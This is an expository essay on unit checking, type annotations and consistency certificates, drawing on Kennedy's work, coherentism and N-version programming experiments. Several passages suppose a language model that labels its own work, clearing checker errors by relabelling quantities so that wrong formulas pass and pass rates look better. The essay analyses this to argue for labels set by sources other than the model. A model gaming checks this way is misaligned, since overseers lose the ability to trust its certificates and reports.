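# What consistency checks certify when the model also writes the annotations being checked

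## Annotations, unit checks and who writes the labels

A consistency check mechanically tests whether a set of labels obeys the rules for combining them. For example, scientists have long checked physical units with pen and paper to catch mistakes in equations, and software can now do this for whole programs. Such a check compares labels only with one another, not with the things they describe. That limit matters most when one author, human or machine, writes both the calculation and its labels.

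Suppose a program calculates a car's speed from distance and time with the line `v = d / t`. The programmer labels d in metres, t in seconds and v in metres per second. A unit checker divides metres by seconds and passes the line because the result matches the label on v. If the programmer types `v = d * t` by mistake, the checker gets metre-seconds, which don't match the label, and reports an error. The programmer can clear the error by restoring the division, but also by keeping the multiplication and relabelling t as "per second", the unit of a frequency. Metres multiplied by "per second" give metres per second, so the line passes even though the formula is still wrong.

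| Line of code | Label on d | Label on t | Label on v | Check | Computed speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `v = d / t` | metre | second | metre per second | pass | 5 |
| `v = d * t` | metre | second | metre per second | fail | 2,000 |
| `v = d * t` | metre | per second | metre per second | pass | 2,000 |

The last row follows the rules of units but is wrong, because the stopwatch gave seconds. The check can't detect this because the program contains no record of the stopwatch. This is a false acceptance, meaning wrong work that passes its check. Correct work that fails its check is a false alarm.

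### What a unit checker works with

*Annotation-less Unit Type Inference for C* (Guo and McCamant, 2005) defines a dimension as a measurable attribute, such as length or mass, and a unit as a standard amount of some dimension, such as the inch or the kilogram. Several units can share a dimension: metres per second and miles per hour both measure speed. Kennedy notes in *Dimension Types* (1994) that two units of the same dimension usually differ only by a scaling factor, though Celsius and Fahrenheit are an exception. Quantities must have the same unit to be added, subtracted or compared, while multiplying or dividing two quantities multiplies or divides their units. A checker can turn these rules into linear equations and solve them.

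A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number or a string of text. A type annotation is a label in the code that gives a variable's type. A type checker is a program that tests every operation in the code against the rules for those types, usually before the code runs. A unit checker is a type checker whose types are units.

Programmers need not label every variable, because a checker can often work out the missing units from the operations that connect the variables, which is called unit inference. Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues (2020) note in *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* that in `v = d / t`, labelling d and t settles the unit of v, but labelling only v settles neither of the others. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, use the equation for the height of a thrown object, x = ½at² + v₀t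 + x₀. Once the programmer has labelled the acceleration a, the starting speed v₀ and the height x, their tool works out that t is in seconds and x₀ in metres. The inferred labels follow from the ones the programmer supplied, so they are only as reliable as those.

*Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (Ore, Elbaum and colleagues, 2018) describes three elements of type checking: a type system, which is the abstract set of rules; a mechanism that enforces the rules; and an association that links each variable in the program to its type. The association matters here because a language model can take over that job while the rules and the mechanism stay unchanged.

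Programming languages often associate variables with everyday types automatically, but a developer typically has to annotate physical units by hand, using clues in the code. In the line `dist_meters = r * time_seconds`, an example from Ore and colleagues, the names of two variables suggest their units, from which the developer can work out that r is in metres per second. In `x = 0.01`, followed by the comment "1 cm", only the comment shows that x is in metres. Danish and colleagues conclude that software can only partly automate annotation, since a meaningful annotation requires knowledge of the subject and of what the programmer intended. They looked for that knowledge in the documentation of scientific programs, but the documentation was often incomplete and sometimes didn't exist.

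### Labels that fit and labels that are true

Labels can be coherent without being true. They are coherent if every operation in the program obeys the rules under its variables' labels, and true if each variable holds the quantity its label names. Danish and colleagues' program for the thrown object sets a to −9.8, the acceleration of gravity in metres per second squared. If someone replaces "metre" with "foot" in every label, each term of the equation still comes out in feet and the check still passes, but the program now describes an object that falls with less than a third of the real acceleration.

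Guo and McCamant encountered this problem in existing code while labelling a program that computes the energy a cyclist uses. The program contained two conversion factors, one for miles per hour and one for kilometres per hour, and somebody had swapped the comments beside them. Guo and McCamant trusted the comments and entered a wrong unit, and their tool could not detect the mistake. They became suspicious only when the tool inferred unexpected units for other variables, and they then traced the error to the comments. The inference helped because they had their own expectations to compare its output with.

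The standard guarantee for unit checkers has the same limit, since it is relative to the annotations. Jiang and Su's *Osprey* (2006) presents a unit checker for C and states that it is sound: if the checker finds no unit errors in a program, the program has none, leaving aside certain unsafe features of C such as type casts. A unit error here is a conflict among the labels and the operations. A pass therefore guarantees that the results are in the units on their labels only if the labels on the inputs are true. Otherwise, it shows only that the labels are consistent with one another and with the operations.

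Without annotations, a pass establishes even less, because Osprey can satisfy every equation by treating each variable as a unitless number, and unit errors go undetected. Jiang and Su designed it to warn how many more annotations are needed to make the solution unique, but false annotations can meet that requirement just as easily.

Checking coherence is still useful because false labels often conflict. If a programmer labels a variable in radians and then assigns it the value 180 with the label "degree", Osprey reports the mismatch. Jiang and Su advise programmers to annotate more than the tool needs, because the redundancy exposes mistakes in the annotations. This works when the mistakes are unrelated, but not for the thrown object in feet, where one misunderstanding produced all the labels and none of them conflict.

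The same distinction applies to richer kinds of annotation. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, and a program verifier checks whether the program does it. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a program meant to split a number C into two factors, with a specification that asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the specification did not rule out 1 as a factor. Even if it did, a program that answers −1 and −14 would satisfy it. Smith concludes that a so-called proof of correctness shows only the "relative consistency" of two formal descriptions, and that when the two disagree there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. He adds that in practice people adjust both until they agree.

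Even a specification that captures its author's intention can rest on a wrong model of the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have revealed the problem, because the specification and the program would both have relied on the same model of the sky, which left out the moon. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models."

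Ordinary types are also specifications, but weak ones. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of a function named `inc`, for "increment", annotated as taking and returning a whole number. Its body subtracts one, but it passes the type check because the result is still a whole number. The annotation doesn't state the intended property, that the result should be larger than the input. The newsletter also discusses proofs about "leftpad", a routine that pads text to a given width. The proofs established that the padded text has the right length by the program's character count, but users wanted text with the right width on the screen, and the two differ for some Unicode characters.

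### Who writes the labels

Researchers worked out how to check units in programs decades ago. Novak's *Conversion of Units of Measurement* (1995) records that Gehani argued in 1977 for checking units before a program runs. In 1978, Karr and Loveman's *Incorporation of units into programming languages* gave a method for declaring relations among units, such as that a yard is three feet, and converting between them automatically. House extended Pascal in 1983 so that one function could work with many dimensions. Wand and O'Keefe applied inference to units in 1991, and in 1994 Kennedy described an algorithm that finds the most general dimensions for any expression that has consistent ones. Kennedy's research reached working programmers in 2008, when Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* announced that F# would check and infer units. According to *Units of Measure*, a chapter of the F# specification,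 the units play no role when the program runs, and the finished program computes with bare numbers.

Danish and colleagues report that unit checking remains rare in scientific computing, and suggest that the work of writing annotations is one reason. Orchard and colleagues estimate that a weather and climate model of over a million lines, such as the one at Britain's Met Office, would need about 100,000 unit annotations if programmers had to label every variable. In an experiment by Ore and colleagues, people with programming experience took an average of 136 seconds to produce one correct annotation for code they had not seen before, and they often chose the wrong one. At that rate, 100,000 annotations would take nearly 3,800 hours, close to two years of full-time work for one person. Orchard and colleagues cite a study of small Fortran programs in which inference reduced the annotation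 work by about 80%, but a similar reduction here would still leave several hundred hours.

A language model can write these labels in place of human annotators. It is a program that computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train it on very large amounts of text. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which is a series of intermediate steps in words, formulas or code. Each step depends on the text of the steps before it. Unit checkers and type checkers can do little with ordinary prose but can work on labeled steps, so developers who want to check the reasoning mechanically need labels. A person spends about two minutes on one label, and a current model can produce several thousand words in that time. No team of annotators could keep up, but the model can label its own output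 at almost no extra cost.

In self-annotation, the model that produced the work also writes the annotations the checker uses to test it. Programmers do something similar when they label their own code, and they can make the same errors. A model that has mistaken a stopwatch reading for a frequency may well write both the wrong formula and the wrong label in one pass, and the checker then reports no error. If the checker does report an error and the model is allowed to edit both the formula and the labels, it can clear the report with either of the two repairs to `v = d * t`. The certificate, meaning the record that the work passed, is the same whichever repair the model makes.

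An independent annotation rules out one of those repairs. Its content comes from a source other than the author of the work, such as an interface document, a reference table, a measurement or another person. If the stopwatch's manual fixes the label on t as seconds and the model cannot change it, `v = d * t` can no longer pass with v in metres per second and d in metres. The model could still mislabel d, so how much one outside label protects depends on which other labels it constrains.

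## What the algebra of units can and cannot detect

A unit checker solves a system of linear equations. Those equations determine exactly which errors it can detect and which labels someone other than the author must set first.

### From code to equations

A compound unit is a product of powers of base units. Metres per second, for example, is the metre to the power 1 times the second to the power −1. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. A speed times a time therefore has exponent 1 for the metre and −1 + 1 = 0 for the second, which makes it a length.

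Guo and McCamant's tool reads a C program and writes an equation for each operation that restricts the labels. In the table below, P, Q and R are the exponents of one base unit, such as the metre, in the labels on p, q and r.

| Code | Equation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `p = q + r` | P = Q = R | only like quantities can be added |
| `p = q * r` | P = Q + R | multiplying adds exponents |
| `p = q / r` | P = Q − R | dividing subtracts exponents |
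| `p = sqrt(q)` | Q = P + P | p times p must give q |

Subtraction and comparison restrict the labels in the same way as addition. Every term in these equations is an unknown exponent times a whole number, so moving all the terms to one side leaves zero on the other. If A is the matrix of these whole numbers, with a row for each equation and a column for each unknown, and x is the list of exponents, then the labels pass exactly when Ax = 0.

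Exponents of the metre never mix with exponents of the second, so each base unit has its own copy of the equations, and the labels must satisfy every copy. In Wand and O'Keefe's system, as Kennedy describes it, a label is a row of exponents, one for each base dimension. Their algorithm solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts equations from one another to eliminate the unknowns. Jiang and Su's checker, Osprey, turns each constraint into eight equations, one for each of the seven base dimensions of the International System of Units and one for the scale factor that distinguishes, say, centimetres from metres.

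### A program that adds two energies

Guo and McCamant's running example computes the energy of a moving object:

```
kinetic = 0.5 * mass * velocity * velocity;
potential = mass * height * 9.8;
```

The program then prints `kinetic + potential`, followed by a "J" for joules. The tool ignores the "J", which is only text, but it requires the two energies to have the same unit because they are added.

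At first the tool assigns an unknown to every variable, every number and every intermediate result, which makes twelve unknowns and eight equations. It then substitutes the intermediate results away and merges the two energies, which leaves six unknowns and two equations. Write V for the exponent in the label on velocity, M for mass, H for height and E for the energies. The numbers in the code need labels too, because 9.8 is an acceleration, so write C for the constant 0.5 and G for the constant 9.8. The equations are 2V + M + C = E and M + G + H = E, or as a grid:

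| Equation from | V | M | C | G | H | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kinetic energy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| potential energy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The true labels have these exponents:

| Base unit | V | M | C | G | H | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| second | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| kilogram | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The check for the metre multiplies its row by each row of the grid and adds the products. The kinetic equation gives 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and the potential equation gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The rows for the second and the kilogram also give zero, so the program passes.

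The true labels are one solution among infinitely many. The number of labels an annotator can choose freely is the number of unknowns minus the number of independent equations (the rank of the grid), here 6 − 2 = 4. Guo and McCamant's tool takes velocity, mass, 0.5 and 9.8 as the free ones and expresses energy and height in terms of them, as E = 2V + M + C and H = 2V + C − G. The tool finds units for height and energy that fit any units the annotator writes on those four, however absurd. Labels can conflict only if at least one of them is already determined by the others.

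The all-dimensionless labelling that Osprey can fall back on is a solution for every program, because it turns every equation into 0 = 0. For some programs it is the only solution. Guo and McCamant mention the one-line program a = a², whose single equation, P = 2P, forces P to be zero. A unit check therefore cannot reject any program unless some labels are fixed in advance.

An annotator can also exchange "metre" and "second" in every label of the energy program. Heights are then in seconds and velocities in seconds per metre, but the check still passes because the same equations apply separately to each base unit.

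### Dropping a factor of velocity

Suppose the programmer forgets one factor of velocity and writes `kinetic = 0.5 * mass * velocity`. For a mass of 2 kilograms moving at 10 metres per second at a height of 5 metres, the correct program gives 100 + 98 = 198 joules, while the faulty one gives 10 + 98 = 108.

The first equation becomes V + M + C = E. With the true labels, the metre has power 1 on the left side and power 2 on the right, so the check fails. If the annotator relabels 0.5 as metres per second, C becomes 1 for the metre and −1 for the second. Both sides are then in kilogram metres squared per second squared, and the program passes but still prints 108.

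Relabelling a number this way does not look suspicious in itself, since 9.8 on the next line does have a unit. Guo and McCamant's tool leaves the label on 0.5 open for a similar reason. It treats a few well-known constants, such as 2.71828, as dimensionless. It also assumes that a very specific number like 745.7, which converts horsepower to watts, has the same unit wherever it appears. But 0.5 can be half of anything, and Guo and McCamant were not confident that it would always be dimensionless.

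Like the correct program, the faulty one has six unknowns and two independent equations, which leaves four free choices, so the error can't be detected from the equations alone. A conflict can come only from labels that the annotator can't change. In general, an error is detectable only if no labelling satisfies both the equations and the labels fixed from outside. The table applies this rule to the missing factor, with true labels in the first column.

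| Labels fixed from outside | Other labels that let the faulty program pass |
|---|---|
| none | everything dimensionless |
| velocity, mass, 0.5, 9.8 | height in seconds, energy in kilogram metres per second |
| all except 0.5 | 0.5 in metres per second |
| all except velocity | velocity in metres squared per second squared |
| 0.5, velocity, mass, energy | no labels: the check fails |
| 0.5, velocity, 9.8, height | no labels: the check fails |

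The number of outside labels is a poor guide to how much protection they give, since five fixed labels can miss the error while four catch it. Detection depends on whether the equations can be combined so that every free label cancels. In the last row of the table, the free labels are mass and energy. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes both and leaves V + C = G + H. Under the true labels, the left side is in metres per second and the right side is in metres squared per second squared, and no choice of label for mass or energy can fix that mismatch.

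The same calculation gives the smallest sets of outside labels that detect this error. Each set must include 0.5 and velocity, because relabelling either one alone is enough to hide the error. It must also include either both mass and energy or both 9.8 and height. Fixing 0.5 as dimensionless rules out the most obvious relabelling but isn't enough by itself to detect the error.

The check passes in the second row, but a person who read the inferred labels would notice a height in seconds. Guo and McCamant found the swapped comments in the cycling program in much the same way, by noticing unexpected units.

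### Labels that a language or a library can fix

The rules of a programming language can supply some of the fixed labels. In the system that Kennedy described in 1994, every number written in the code is dimensionless, so a programmer has to express an acceleration by multiplying 9.8 by named constants for the base units. To hide the missing factor of velocity in that system, the annotator would have to change the code to something like `0.5 * metre / sec`, which a reader can see. F# is more permissive and lets an author attach units directly to a number, as in the example `1000.0<g/kg>` from Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*. This is convenient for real conversion factors, but it also lets an author hide the missing factor by writing `0.5<m/s>`.

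Mathematics can also determine labels. An exponential, logarithm or sine makes sense only for a dimensionless input, so a library can set that label for every program that calls the function. Jiang and Su illustrate this with a short program that computes an electron's energy after it passes through a layer of material. The program divides the layer's thickness by the result of a function named `radiationLength` and passes the quotient to the exponential function `exp`.

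The function's name suggests that it returns a length, but Osprey infers metres squared per kilogram from the labels on its inputs. Thickness is in metres, so the quotient is not dimensionless, and Osprey reports an error. The code has two mistakes: the function returns the reciprocal of the correct expression, and the calling line omits the material's density. Without the fixed label on `exp`, the quotient could have had any unit and both mistakes would have passed. If the author could also relabel the thickness as metres squared per kilogram, the mistakes would pass even with the label on `exp` fixed.

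Which errors can be detected also depends on which exponents the language allows. Suppose the programmer writes three factors of velocity instead of two, and every label is fixed except the one on velocity. If V is the exponent of the metre in velocity's unit, then 3V = 2, so V must be ⅔. Wand and O'Keefe's system accepts the error because it allows fractional exponents, while Kennedy's rejects it because it allows only integers. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, argues that a fractional power of a base unit would be a reason to revise the set of base units.

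### What a pass guarantees about behaviour

A pass shows that some equations hold. It also guarantees, as Kennedy's 1997 paper proves, that changing the units of the inputs changes the program's numerical result by the factor that the labels imply.

Take a function f that accepts a number in any unit u and returns a number in u². Kennedy's theorem implies that f(k × x) = k² × f(x) for every positive number k. For example, if x is a mass in kilograms, multiplying it by 2.2 converts it to pounds and multiplies the result of f by 2.2², or 4.84. We can conclude this from the unit labels without reading the code inside f.

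The proof has four steps.

1. Kennedy defines what each program computes in terms of bare numbers, ignoring the units completely.
2. Kennedy then defines which numbers correspond under a change of units. If the change multiplies values in u by k, then r corresponds to k × r at the label u and to k² × r at the label u². A dimensionless number corresponds only to itself, and so does an answer of true or false. Two functions correspond if they turn corresponding inputs into corresponding outputs.
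3. The basic operations preserve this correspondence. Adding k × x and k × y gives k × (x + y), and multiplying them gives k² × x × y. Comparing k × x with k × y gives the same answer as comparing x with y, provided that k is positive. Zero can have any unit, since k × 0 is still 0.
4. The typing rules build larger expressions from smaller ones, and each rule preserves the correspondence as well. It therefore holds for the whole program.

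As a special case, if a program uses named constants for the kilogram, the metre and the second and returns true or false, its answer is the same whatever positive numbers those constants stand for.

The energy program illustrates the theorem. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the velocity, the height and the 9.8 by 100. The label on the result contains metres squared, so the result should grow by a factor of 10,000. The program now computes 1,000,000 + 980,000 = 1,980,000, which is 10,000 times the original 198.

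The faulty program fails this test if the labels are true. After the switch to centimetres, it computes 1,000 + 980,000 = 981,000 instead of 1,080,000, which is 10,000 times its earlier answer. But if 0.5 is falsely labelled as metres per second, the switch also turns 0.5 into 50, and the kinetic term becomes 50 × 2 × 1,000 = 100,000. The total is then exactly 1,080,000, as Kennedy's theorem requires, so the faulty program passes.

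| Program | Label on 0.5 | Result in metres | Result in centimetres | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | dimensionless | 198 | 1,980,000 | 10,000 |
| one velocity missing | dimensionless | 108 | 981,000 | about 9,083 |
| one velocity missing | metre per second | 108 | 1,080,000 | 10,000 |

The result is therefore a theorem about the program given its labels. The labels are a premise of the proof, and they determine which numbers have to change when the units change. If the labels pass the check, the theorem correctly describes how the program responds when someone rescales its numbers as the labels specify. Whether a real change of units would rescale them that way depends on facts about the world, which the proof cannot establish. For example, it cannot establish that the one-half in the formula for kinetic energy stays the same in every system of units.

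If every label is dimensionless, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the same inputs give the same result, because dimensionless numbers correspond only to themselves.

By the theorem, each of the four free choices in the energy program is also a separate way of rescaling the numbers. Velocity can be multiplied by a, mass by b, the constant 0.5 by c and the constant 9.8 by d. If height is then multiplied by a²c/d, both energies and their sum are multiplied by a²bc. These two factors are the expressions for H and E from the constraint equations, with scale factors in place of exponents.

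The converse of the theorem is false, because a program can respond correctly to every change of units and still fail the check. Kennedy (1996), in *Programming languages and dimensions*, gives the equation (v − v)(v + t) = 0, where v is a velocity and t a time. The equation fails the check because it adds a velocity to a time, but it holds in every system of units because v − v is zero.

The geometric mean is a more practical case. It is the nth root of the product of n numbers, so the geometric mean of several lengths should be a length. But the unit of the product depends on how many numbers there are, and Kennedy's type system cannot express that, so it accepts the usual code only for dimensionless numbers. Rittri's trick avoids this false alarm by dividing every number by the size of the first, taking the geometric mean of the ratios, and multiplying the result by the size of the first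 number.

### Declaring a function for every unit

An outside source can fix the label on a whole function rather than on single variables. An interface document might require a function that takes a mass, a velocity, an acceleration and a height, and returns an energy, whatever units the caller uses for mass, length and time. This requirement is much stronger than a list of labels in metres and seconds. Kennedy's language provides no constant with the unit of a speed inside such a function, because the function has to work for any choice of units. The annotator therefore cannot relabel 0.5 as metres per second.

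Declaring a function's units can rule out almost every program. Kennedy proves that with ordinary arithmetic nobody can write a useful function that, for every unit u, takes a number in u² and returns one in u. Only nine functions have that type, and each either returns zero or never finishes, depending on whether its input is negative, zero or positive.

A function given only a number in u² cannot compute its square root using arithmetic. Numerical methods for finding a square root begin with a guess in the unit u, and arithmetic cannot turn a number in u² into a nonzero number in u. The function becomes possible if the caller supplies a first guess as a second input.

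The 1994 system provides square root as a built-in operation with the expected label. The checker cannot derive that label from the arithmetic, so it accepts the label without checking it, as it does the label on an input.

### Errors that pass with true labels

If every label is true and fixed, Kennedy's version of the Pi theorem, a classical result about physical equations, shows how much freedom remains. A function of positive inputs is equivalent to a function of n − r dimensionless numbers, where n is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent units among them.

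A function that computes an energy from a mass m and a velocity v must have the form K × m × v², where K is a plain number, because m and v have independent units and cannot be combined into a unitless quantity. The check therefore rejects a program that omits the square on the velocity, but it accepts any value of K. If a programmer forgets the one-half in the formula for kinetic energy, the program passes the check and returns twice the correct value.

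Adding gravity g and height h gives four inputs and three independent units, which leaves one dimensionless number, gh/v². Every function that passes has the form m × v² × F(gh/v²), where F can be any function the language can compute. The correct choice is F(r) = ½ + r, but F(r) = ½ − r also passes, even though it subtracts the potential energy instead of adding it.

Physicists who use the same reasoning to guess formulas meet the same limit. Dimensional analysis shows that a pendulum's period is √(l/g) times some function of the starting angle, where l is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It also shows that the mass makes no difference. But it doesn't determine the function, which is close to 2π for small swings. Finding the 2π requires solving the equations of motion or timing a pendulum.

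The table gives several errors of this kind, using the same object as before. The correct answer is 198 joules.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| wrong dimensionless factor | 5 in place of 0.5 | 1,098 |
| wrong sign | `kinetic - potential` | 2 |
| swapped quantities of one dimension | 30 metres of horizontal distance used as the height | 688 |
| torque treated as energy | a torque of 40 newton metres added to the total | 238 |
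| wrong scale, if the check covers only dimensions | height entered as 500 centimetres | 9,900 |

The first two errors are mistakes in F. Better labels cannot expose them, because the labels are already true and the faulty line has the same unit as the correct one. Finding them takes other evidence, such as a worked example with a known answer.

The next two arise because different quantities can share a dimension. A horizontal distance and a height, for example, are both lengths. Kennedy notes that it sometimes makes sense to use separate dimensions for lengths along three axes. This would catch the swap in the table, but not a swap between the heights of two objects.

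Torque, the turning effect of a force, and energy are both a force times a distance, so both have units of kilogram metres squared per second squared, though adding one to the other makes no sense. Kent, Janowski and colleagues (1996), in *Measurement Data*, object that dimensional analysis treats work and torque as equivalent. Dimensional analysis also fails to distinguish a temperature from a difference between two temperatures, so a program that adds today's temperature to yesterday's passes the check, as does one that adds a ten-degree rise to yesterday's temperature.

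Dimensionless quantities are the extreme case, because a dimension check accepts the addition of any one to any other. An angle is dimensionless because it is a ratio of two lengths. A refractive index is also dimensionless, as is the fraction of its speed that a ball keeps after a bounce. Kent and colleagues conclude that dimensional analysis has no adequate treatment for dimensionless quantities.

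They also describe the opposite problem. The rules treat tons of wheat and bushels of wheat as incompatible because one is a weight and the other a volume, even though both measure an amount of wheat. Finer labels could remove both kinds of mistake, but somebody would have to write them, and the annotator can get each new distinction wrong.

Whether a checker catches the last error in the table depends on whether it tracks dimensions or units. Guo and McCamant point out that the line `len1 = 2.54 * len2` can be labelled either way. In terms of dimensions, both variables are lengths and 2.54 is dimensionless. In terms of units, `len1` is in centimetres, `len2` is in inches and 2.54 is in centimetres per inch. If the programmer forgets the 2.54, the line still passes a dimension check because both sides are lengths, but a unit check rejects it, provided that the labels on both variables are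 fixed.

Osprey's eighth equation does this for scale. For a line that converts inches to millimetres, `mm = inch * 25.4`, the programmer marks 25.4 as a conversion factor. Osprey then requires the scales of the two units to differ by that factor. A metre contains 1,000 millimetres or about 39.37 inches, and 1,000 ÷ 39.37 is 25.4, so the line passes. Jiang and Su take logarithms to turn this division into a subtraction, so the same method can solve all eight equations together.

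The equation for scale contains a fixed number, the logarithm of 25.4, so setting every unknown to zero no longer solves it. Osprey can therefore report a mismatch if the programmer types 2.54 instead of 25.4 and both units are correctly labelled and fixed. But if the label on `inch` is free, the equation has a solution in which that variable's unit is 2.54 millimetres long, and the line passes the check.

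## When agreement from one source counts as evidence

The equations show which errors a unit check can miss, but not how much a pass should raise confidence in the work. That depends on the certificate's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that correct work passes divided by the chance that wrong work passes. If correct work always passes and wrong work passes one time in ten, the ratio is 10. If wrong work passes as often as correct work, the ratio is 1 and a pass is not evidence that the work is correct.

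Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 800 correct and 200 wrong, and all the correct ones pass the check. If 10% of the wrong ones also pass, the check accepts 820 solutions, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong. If the model instead adjusts its annotations to fit its solutions, so that 90% of the wrong ones pass, the check accepts 980 solutions, of which 180 (18.4%) are wrong. With no check, 20% would be wrong.

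| Wrong solutions that pass | Likelihood ratio | Solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 980 | 180 | 18.4% |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The odds give the same results. Before the check, the odds that a solution is correct are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which gives 40 to 1 in the first row and about 4.4 to 1 in the third. The pass rate rises from 82% to 98% as the check gets weaker, so a developer who watches only the pass rate could mistake labels adjusted to pass the check for better solutions.

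A second check helps only if it catches wrong solutions that the first one misses. Suppose it also catches nine wrong solutions in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the first check's, 2 of the 20 remaining wrong solutions pass both checks, and 0.25% of accepted solutions are wrong. If it misses the same ones, all 20 pass.

### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have long argued about whether agreement alone can be evidence of truth. According to coherentism, a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Olsson describes two standard objections in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One is that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it is unclear why coherence should be a guide to the outside world. The other is that many incompatible sets can be equally coherent. For example, the program for the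 thrown object is just as coherent with every length in feet as with every length in metres.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement among reports can make a claim probable, but only if each report has some credibility of its own. Lewis wrote that the coherence of a novel "can never have the slightest weight" as evidence that its story happened. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the reports need no credibility of their own. He argued that if enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if all of them are known liars.

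Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, examines the dispute using a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Twenty witnesses who have not conferred all name Smith. If a report has no credibility of its own, a witness is as likely to name Smith when Smith is innocent as when Smith is guilty. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Multiplying the twenty ratios still gives 1, so the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10%. Michael Huemer, Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji each defended this result, on the condition that the reports are independent of one another given whether Smith is guilty.

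A little credibility changes the result. Witnesses might name the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise pick one of the nine innocent suspects at random. Each would then name Smith with probability 0.2 if Smith is guilty and 0.089 if not, a likelihood ratio of 2.25.

| Independent witnesses who name Smith | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 87% |
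| 10 | 99.7% |

Agreement can be strong evidence even when each report is more likely to be false than true, as BonJour argued, but only if the witnesses do better than chance, as Lewis argued. BonJour's liars seem to be a counterexample to Lewis's condition because false stories would normally differ, but Olsson and Shogenji explain why they are not. If a witness is equally likely to be a perfect truth-teller or a perfect liar, the first report alone raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, because a liar could have chosen any of nine false names. This witness therefore has some credibility. A witness with no credibility would be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

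Roche defends coherentism by arguing that it should be tested on sources whose reliability is unknown, not on sources that are probably unreliable. If coherence raises the probability of truth when reliability is unknown, the result about witnesses with no credibility does not refute coherentism.

A more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence based on probabilities can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is the more likely to be true, even if the sources are equally reliable and the sets start out equally probable. Olsson proved a similar result. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield had earlier described a detective whose evidence points to a Mr Dunnit, but a credible witness saw Dunnit elsewhere. Adding the belief that Dunnit has an identical twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together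 better. But the larger set cannot be more probable than the smaller one, because it contains an extra claim that could be false. In the energy program, the label "metres per second" on the constant 0.5 likewise makes the annotations fit together better by adding a claim that could be false.

Lewis's critics and defenders agree that independence matters, and self-annotation is weakest on this point. If one witness from the table above writes ten copies of the same statement, the probability of Smith's guilt is 20%, not 99.7%. Labels from one model can resemble those copies.

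### Programs that failed together

Separate authors do not guarantee independence either. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method's advocates expected the versions to fail independently. Some also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating any output they agreed on as correct.

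Knight and Leveson tested that expectation directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

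Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 joint failures.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them can be 0 degrees but forgot that it can also be 180. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier users had already debugged. Programs from different universities also shared failures.

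Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the programs in the experiment were small classroom exercises, that the testing was inadequate, and that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that none of those experiments had tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough to show independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

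The reply also gives the average failure rate for groups of three voting programs, which shows how much redundancy helped. The figure for independent failures in the table below follows from the individual failure rates.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | about 700 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Majority of three, as measured | about 40 |

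Voting therefore made the system much more reliable, but by far less than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the method was useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other applications. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities later reached the same conclusion about independence. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, both co-wrote its report, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

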